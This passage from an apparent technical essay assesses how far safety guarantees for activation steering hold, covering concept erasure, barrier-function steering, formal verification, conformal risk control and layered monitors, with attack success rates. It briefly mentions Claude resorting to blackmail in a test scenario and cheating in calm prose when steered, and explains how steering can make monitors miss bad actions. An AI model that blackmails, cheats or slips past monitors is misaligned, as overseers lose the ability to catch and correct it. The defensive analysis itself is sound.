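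An update to the model changes its weights, so the old steering vector may no longer represent the same concept, and the failure rate without steering may have changed too. Even snapshots of one model can differ in relevant ways, as the two versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the blackmail scenario.

If the grader detects only a share s of real failures, the bound on the true failure rate is the calculated bound divided by s. For example, a grader that detects half of all failures raises the bound from 180 clean runs from 1.7% to 3.3%. Luo and colleagues checked their automatic judge against human ratings and found a macro-F1 of only 0.562, so they treated its results as descriptive. A grader can also flag sound runs by mistake. If it does so once in every 1,000 sound runs, a test of 30,000 will produce about 30 false alarms, and someone has to check them all.

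### Theorems about linear edits

*LEACE* (2023) proves a condition for removing a concept from activations so that linear classifiers can't use it. Suppose each activation has a label, such as "risky" or "safe". No linear classifier can predict the label better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every label. "Better" means a lower expected loss, for any convex loss function, such as the one commonly used to train probes. Equal averages are sufficient because, with a convex loss, a linear classifier can do no better on the individual activations than on the averages for each label, and it gives the same output for every label if those averages are equal.

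The smallest edit that makes the averages equal, measured by mean squared change, is:

h becomes h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the overall average activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the directions that correlate with the label after rescaling, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The theorem assumes that the activations have finite means and variances, and that the averages and correlations used to fit the edit match those of the inputs in use. An edit fitted to one set of emails may therefore leave the averages unequal on another set.

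Nonlinear layers can still recover an erased concept. Suppose that after erasure, the risk number is 0 on safe requests and +1 or −1, equally often, on risky ones. Both averages are 0, so the theorem holds, but a layer that computes the absolute value separates the groups perfectly. Even a cut-off at 0.5 identifies half of the risky requests without a false alarm. The theorem allows this because it limits expected loss, not every measure of accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also notes that nonlinear predictors may recover the concept and that equal averages don't make every linear score useless for ranking.

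The paper's experiment shows that the theorem doesn't bound behaviour either. The researchers erased gender from a model's activations on short biographies, and linear classifiers could then predict it no better than chance. A separate classifier predicted each person's profession from the same activations. After the erasure, the typical gap between how often it recognised men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers refitted that classifier to the edited activations, the gap rose to 0.158.

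Erasing a concept such as toxicity might stop a model from telling toxic text from harmless text, which is not the same as making it write harmless text. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, therefore studied edits that move activations from one label, A, to another, B. They considered every affine edit, meaning a matrix multiplication followed by a shift. Among those that give the two groups equal averages, the one with the smallest mean squared change adds the difference of means to activations labelled A:

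h becomes h + μ_B − μ_A

They also derived the smallest affine edit that matches how the activations vary. With a single number and standard deviations σ_A and σ_B, it is:

h becomes μ_B + (σ_B / σ_A)(h − μ_A)

Suppose activations on toxic text have an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, while activations on harmless text have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The first edit changes an activation of 6 to 3, and the second changes it to 2.

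These results assume a concept with two values, known labels for every text, and finite averages and variances. The second result also requires the activations to vary in every direction. "Optimal" means only that the edit is as small as possible. Nobody knows the label of text the model is still writing, so Singh and colleagues edited whichever activations lay closer to the toxic average. On GPT-2 Large, the share of completions rated toxic fell from 25% to 16% with the first edit and to 9% with the second. Those figures don't follow from either theorem, and some methods that need extra training did better.

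Another approach is to bound the change in the output. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) analyses how far adding a vector can move the model's output probabilities, measured by KL divergence. But even a small divergence can still allow failures. Under a limit of 0.1, which Siu and colleagues used, the probability of a particular token can rise from 39% to 61%.

### Barriers in activation space

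Some newer methods define a safe region in activation space and edit an activation only when it leaves that region. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) learn several linear constraints from text labelled safe or unsafe, then use a few optimisation steps to approximate the nearest activation that satisfies all of them. As evidence that this makes a model safer, they report fewer successful attacks, not a theorem about the model's output.

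Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, do prove a theorem. They train a small neural network b(h) to be positive on activations from safe text and negative on those from unsafe text. They then apply a rule from control theory to the step u that the activation takes from one token to the next:

∇b(h)·u + αb(h) ≥ 0

The first term is the rate at which b rises along the step. If α is 0.5, b must rise by at least 1 when it is −2 and may fall by at most 1 when it is +2. According to the theorem, an activation inside the safe region stays there, and one outside moves toward it exponentially.

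The proof assumes that b is smooth and that a simple one-step approximation describes how the activation changes near its current value. The result bears on safety only if b also captures what makes text unsafe. Even then, the theorem allows slow corrections. At α = 0.01, the value used in the main tests, an activation outside the region has to close only 1% of the remaining gap per token, so 37% of the original gap could remain after 100 tokens. BarrierSteer did much better against known attacks than that minimum suggests. On Gemma-2-9B, none of those attacks succeeded, but 53% of adaptive attacks did. Tran and colleagues state that their guarantee applies to activations and is not a worst-case guarantee for the text.

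### A proof for 1,280 prompts

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) proves a result about a model's output on a very small task, choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a quotation. Somani changed the design of a model about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to make it easier to analyse. He replaced some of its attention heads with short programs, then extracted a circuit with three connections. A solver verified that the circuit chooses correctly on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list.

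Running the circuit on every prompt would have established that much. The proof adds a claim about infinitely many edits. Let m be the chosen token's lead in score over its rival, and w the difference between their rows in the output matrix. If an edit changes each number in the final activation by at most ε, the choice can't change as long as:

m > ε × (the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in w)

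In the toy model, w is (1, −2) and the risky request (3, 1) has a lead of 1, so no edit that changes each of the request's two numbers by less than 1/3 can reverse the decision. For Somani's circuit, the smallest such limit across the 1,280 prompts was 0.015.

The proof applies to the rebuilt circuit, not the original model. Somani also reports a counterexample outside the list. A similar task, closing brackets, needed all 144 attention heads for an exact result. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that formal verification so far works only for small networks, but predicts that it will extend to individual properties of models with billions of parameters.

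### Calibrating how cautious to be

Conformal risk control avoids the need to analyse the network. It uses labelled test cases to set how cautious a system should be. *CORA* (2026) applies it to an agent that operates a phone. The agent gives each proposed action a risk score and carries it out only if the score is at most τ. Given n labelled actions, the researchers choose the largest τ for which:

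(number of harmful actions it would carry out + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target rate

With 999 labelled actions and a target of 1%, the chosen τ may let through at most nine harmful ones. A target of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 labelled actions, even if τ lets no harmful ones through. That is fewer than the 30,000 above because this guarantee concerns the average over many repetitions of the calibration, so a single unlucky calibration can leave a higher rate.

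The formula counts a blocked action as harmless, so the 1% is a share of all proposed actions. If the agent carries out only half of them, up to 2% of the actions it carries out could be harmful.

*NL2RCtrl* (2026) states the three assumptions behind the guarantee. The test cases and future cases must be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on their order. Greater caution must never increase the loss on any input, and the most cautious setting must meet the target. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), the second assumption lets the search move from aggressive settings toward conservative ones and stop at the first that passes.

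A blocking threshold meets the last two conditions, since stricter blocking can only stop more actions and the strictest setting stops them all. Steering strength generally doesn't meet them, because more steering makes some answers worse, as Braun found, and there may be no strength at which the failures stop. A developer can still test a short list of strengths with the Bonferroni correction, which requires neither condition but needs more runs.

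Researchers have also calibrated when to steer. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) steers a robot model by rewording its instructions. A learned score predicts whether rewording will help, and the robot uses the new wording only if the score passes a threshold. With a target of 5% and 99 test cases in which rewording did harm, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score among those cases. If future cases where rewording would do harm are exchangeable with these, the system rewords the instructions in at most 5% of them. The same rule could decide when to apply an activation vector, but it wouldn't limit how often the model fails when steering helps too little or isn't applied.

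*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026), which steers the choice of tokens, has a theorem that requires an exact value function, which nobody has for a real model. The researchers therefore use conformal risk control to limit unnecessary interventions rather than unsafe output.

### An unproved edit as one layer

Defenders of steering can fairly reply that prompts and fine-tuning mostly lack such guarantees too. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* finds that provable guarantees do not yet exist for most defences, including training on human preferences. A developer can still measure a statistical bound for a prompted, fine-tuned or steered model in the same way. The steered model needs its own test because, as Mishra and colleagues proved, ordinary prompts almost never produce its activations.

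A more practical argument for steering is that it can be one safeguard among several. If two safeguards fail on the same run with probability P(both), then:

P(both) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

The benefit of adding a second safeguard depends almost entirely on how often it fails on the same cases as the first. If each misses 10% of bad cases, together they miss 1% if their failures are independent and 10% if they fail on the same cases.

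Tran and colleagues tested several defences separately on the same models, which gives some evidence about it. Each entry shows the success rate of known attacks, then of adaptive attacks:

| Model | No defence | Reminder in the prompt | Fine-tuning | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 20%, 70% | 13%, 66% | 10%, 56% | 0%, 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51%, 74% | 20%, 74% | 30%, 66% | 1%, 20% |
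| Llama2-7B | 6%, 72% | 3%, 2% | 7%, 68% | 1%, 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 24%, 62% | 9%, 40% | 24%, 49% | 1%, 25% |

On Gemma, every defence became much weaker against adaptive attacks, which is enough to make their failures overlap. Suppose 10% of attacks are adaptive, and the reminder and BarrierSteer fail independently within both the adaptive and the non-adaptive group. The reminder would then fail on 18% of all attacks and BarrierSteer on 5.3%. Because nearly all the joint failures come from the adaptive attacks, 3.5% of attacks would get past both defences, compared with the roughly 1% obtained by multiplying the two rates. On Llama the defences had different weaknesses, which is more promising. But the reminder raised refusals of harmless requests there from 42% to 68%, and nobody in this study ran the defences together.

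Adding a monitor to steering doesn't remove the need for a large test. Suppose steering fails once in 100 runs. To show that the monitor misses at most 1% of those failures, a developer needs to see it catch about 300 in a row, and collecting that many takes about 30,000 runs. Staging failures is quicker, but staged failures may be easier to catch than real ones.

Steering can also make the next safeguard less effective. Suppose an agent attempts 100 bad actions in 10,000 runs and a monitor that reads its text misses 10% of them, so 10 get through. Steering cuts the attempts to 40. If the monitor still misses 10%, 4 get through, but if the remaining attempts are harder to spot and it misses 30%, 12 get through, more than without steering. This is a realistic worry because Claude, when steered toward "desperate", cheated in calm, methodical prose. Steering can also disrupt a monitor that reads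 the steered activations, because the vector shifts its readings away from those it was calibrated on.

A safeguard that doesn't depend on the model's activations or wording, such as a permission check before any file is deleted, is less likely to fail for the same reasons as the steering vector. Even with such a safeguard, the developer should run the whole system on the same new tasks with and without the vector, and count how many bad actions get through each time.
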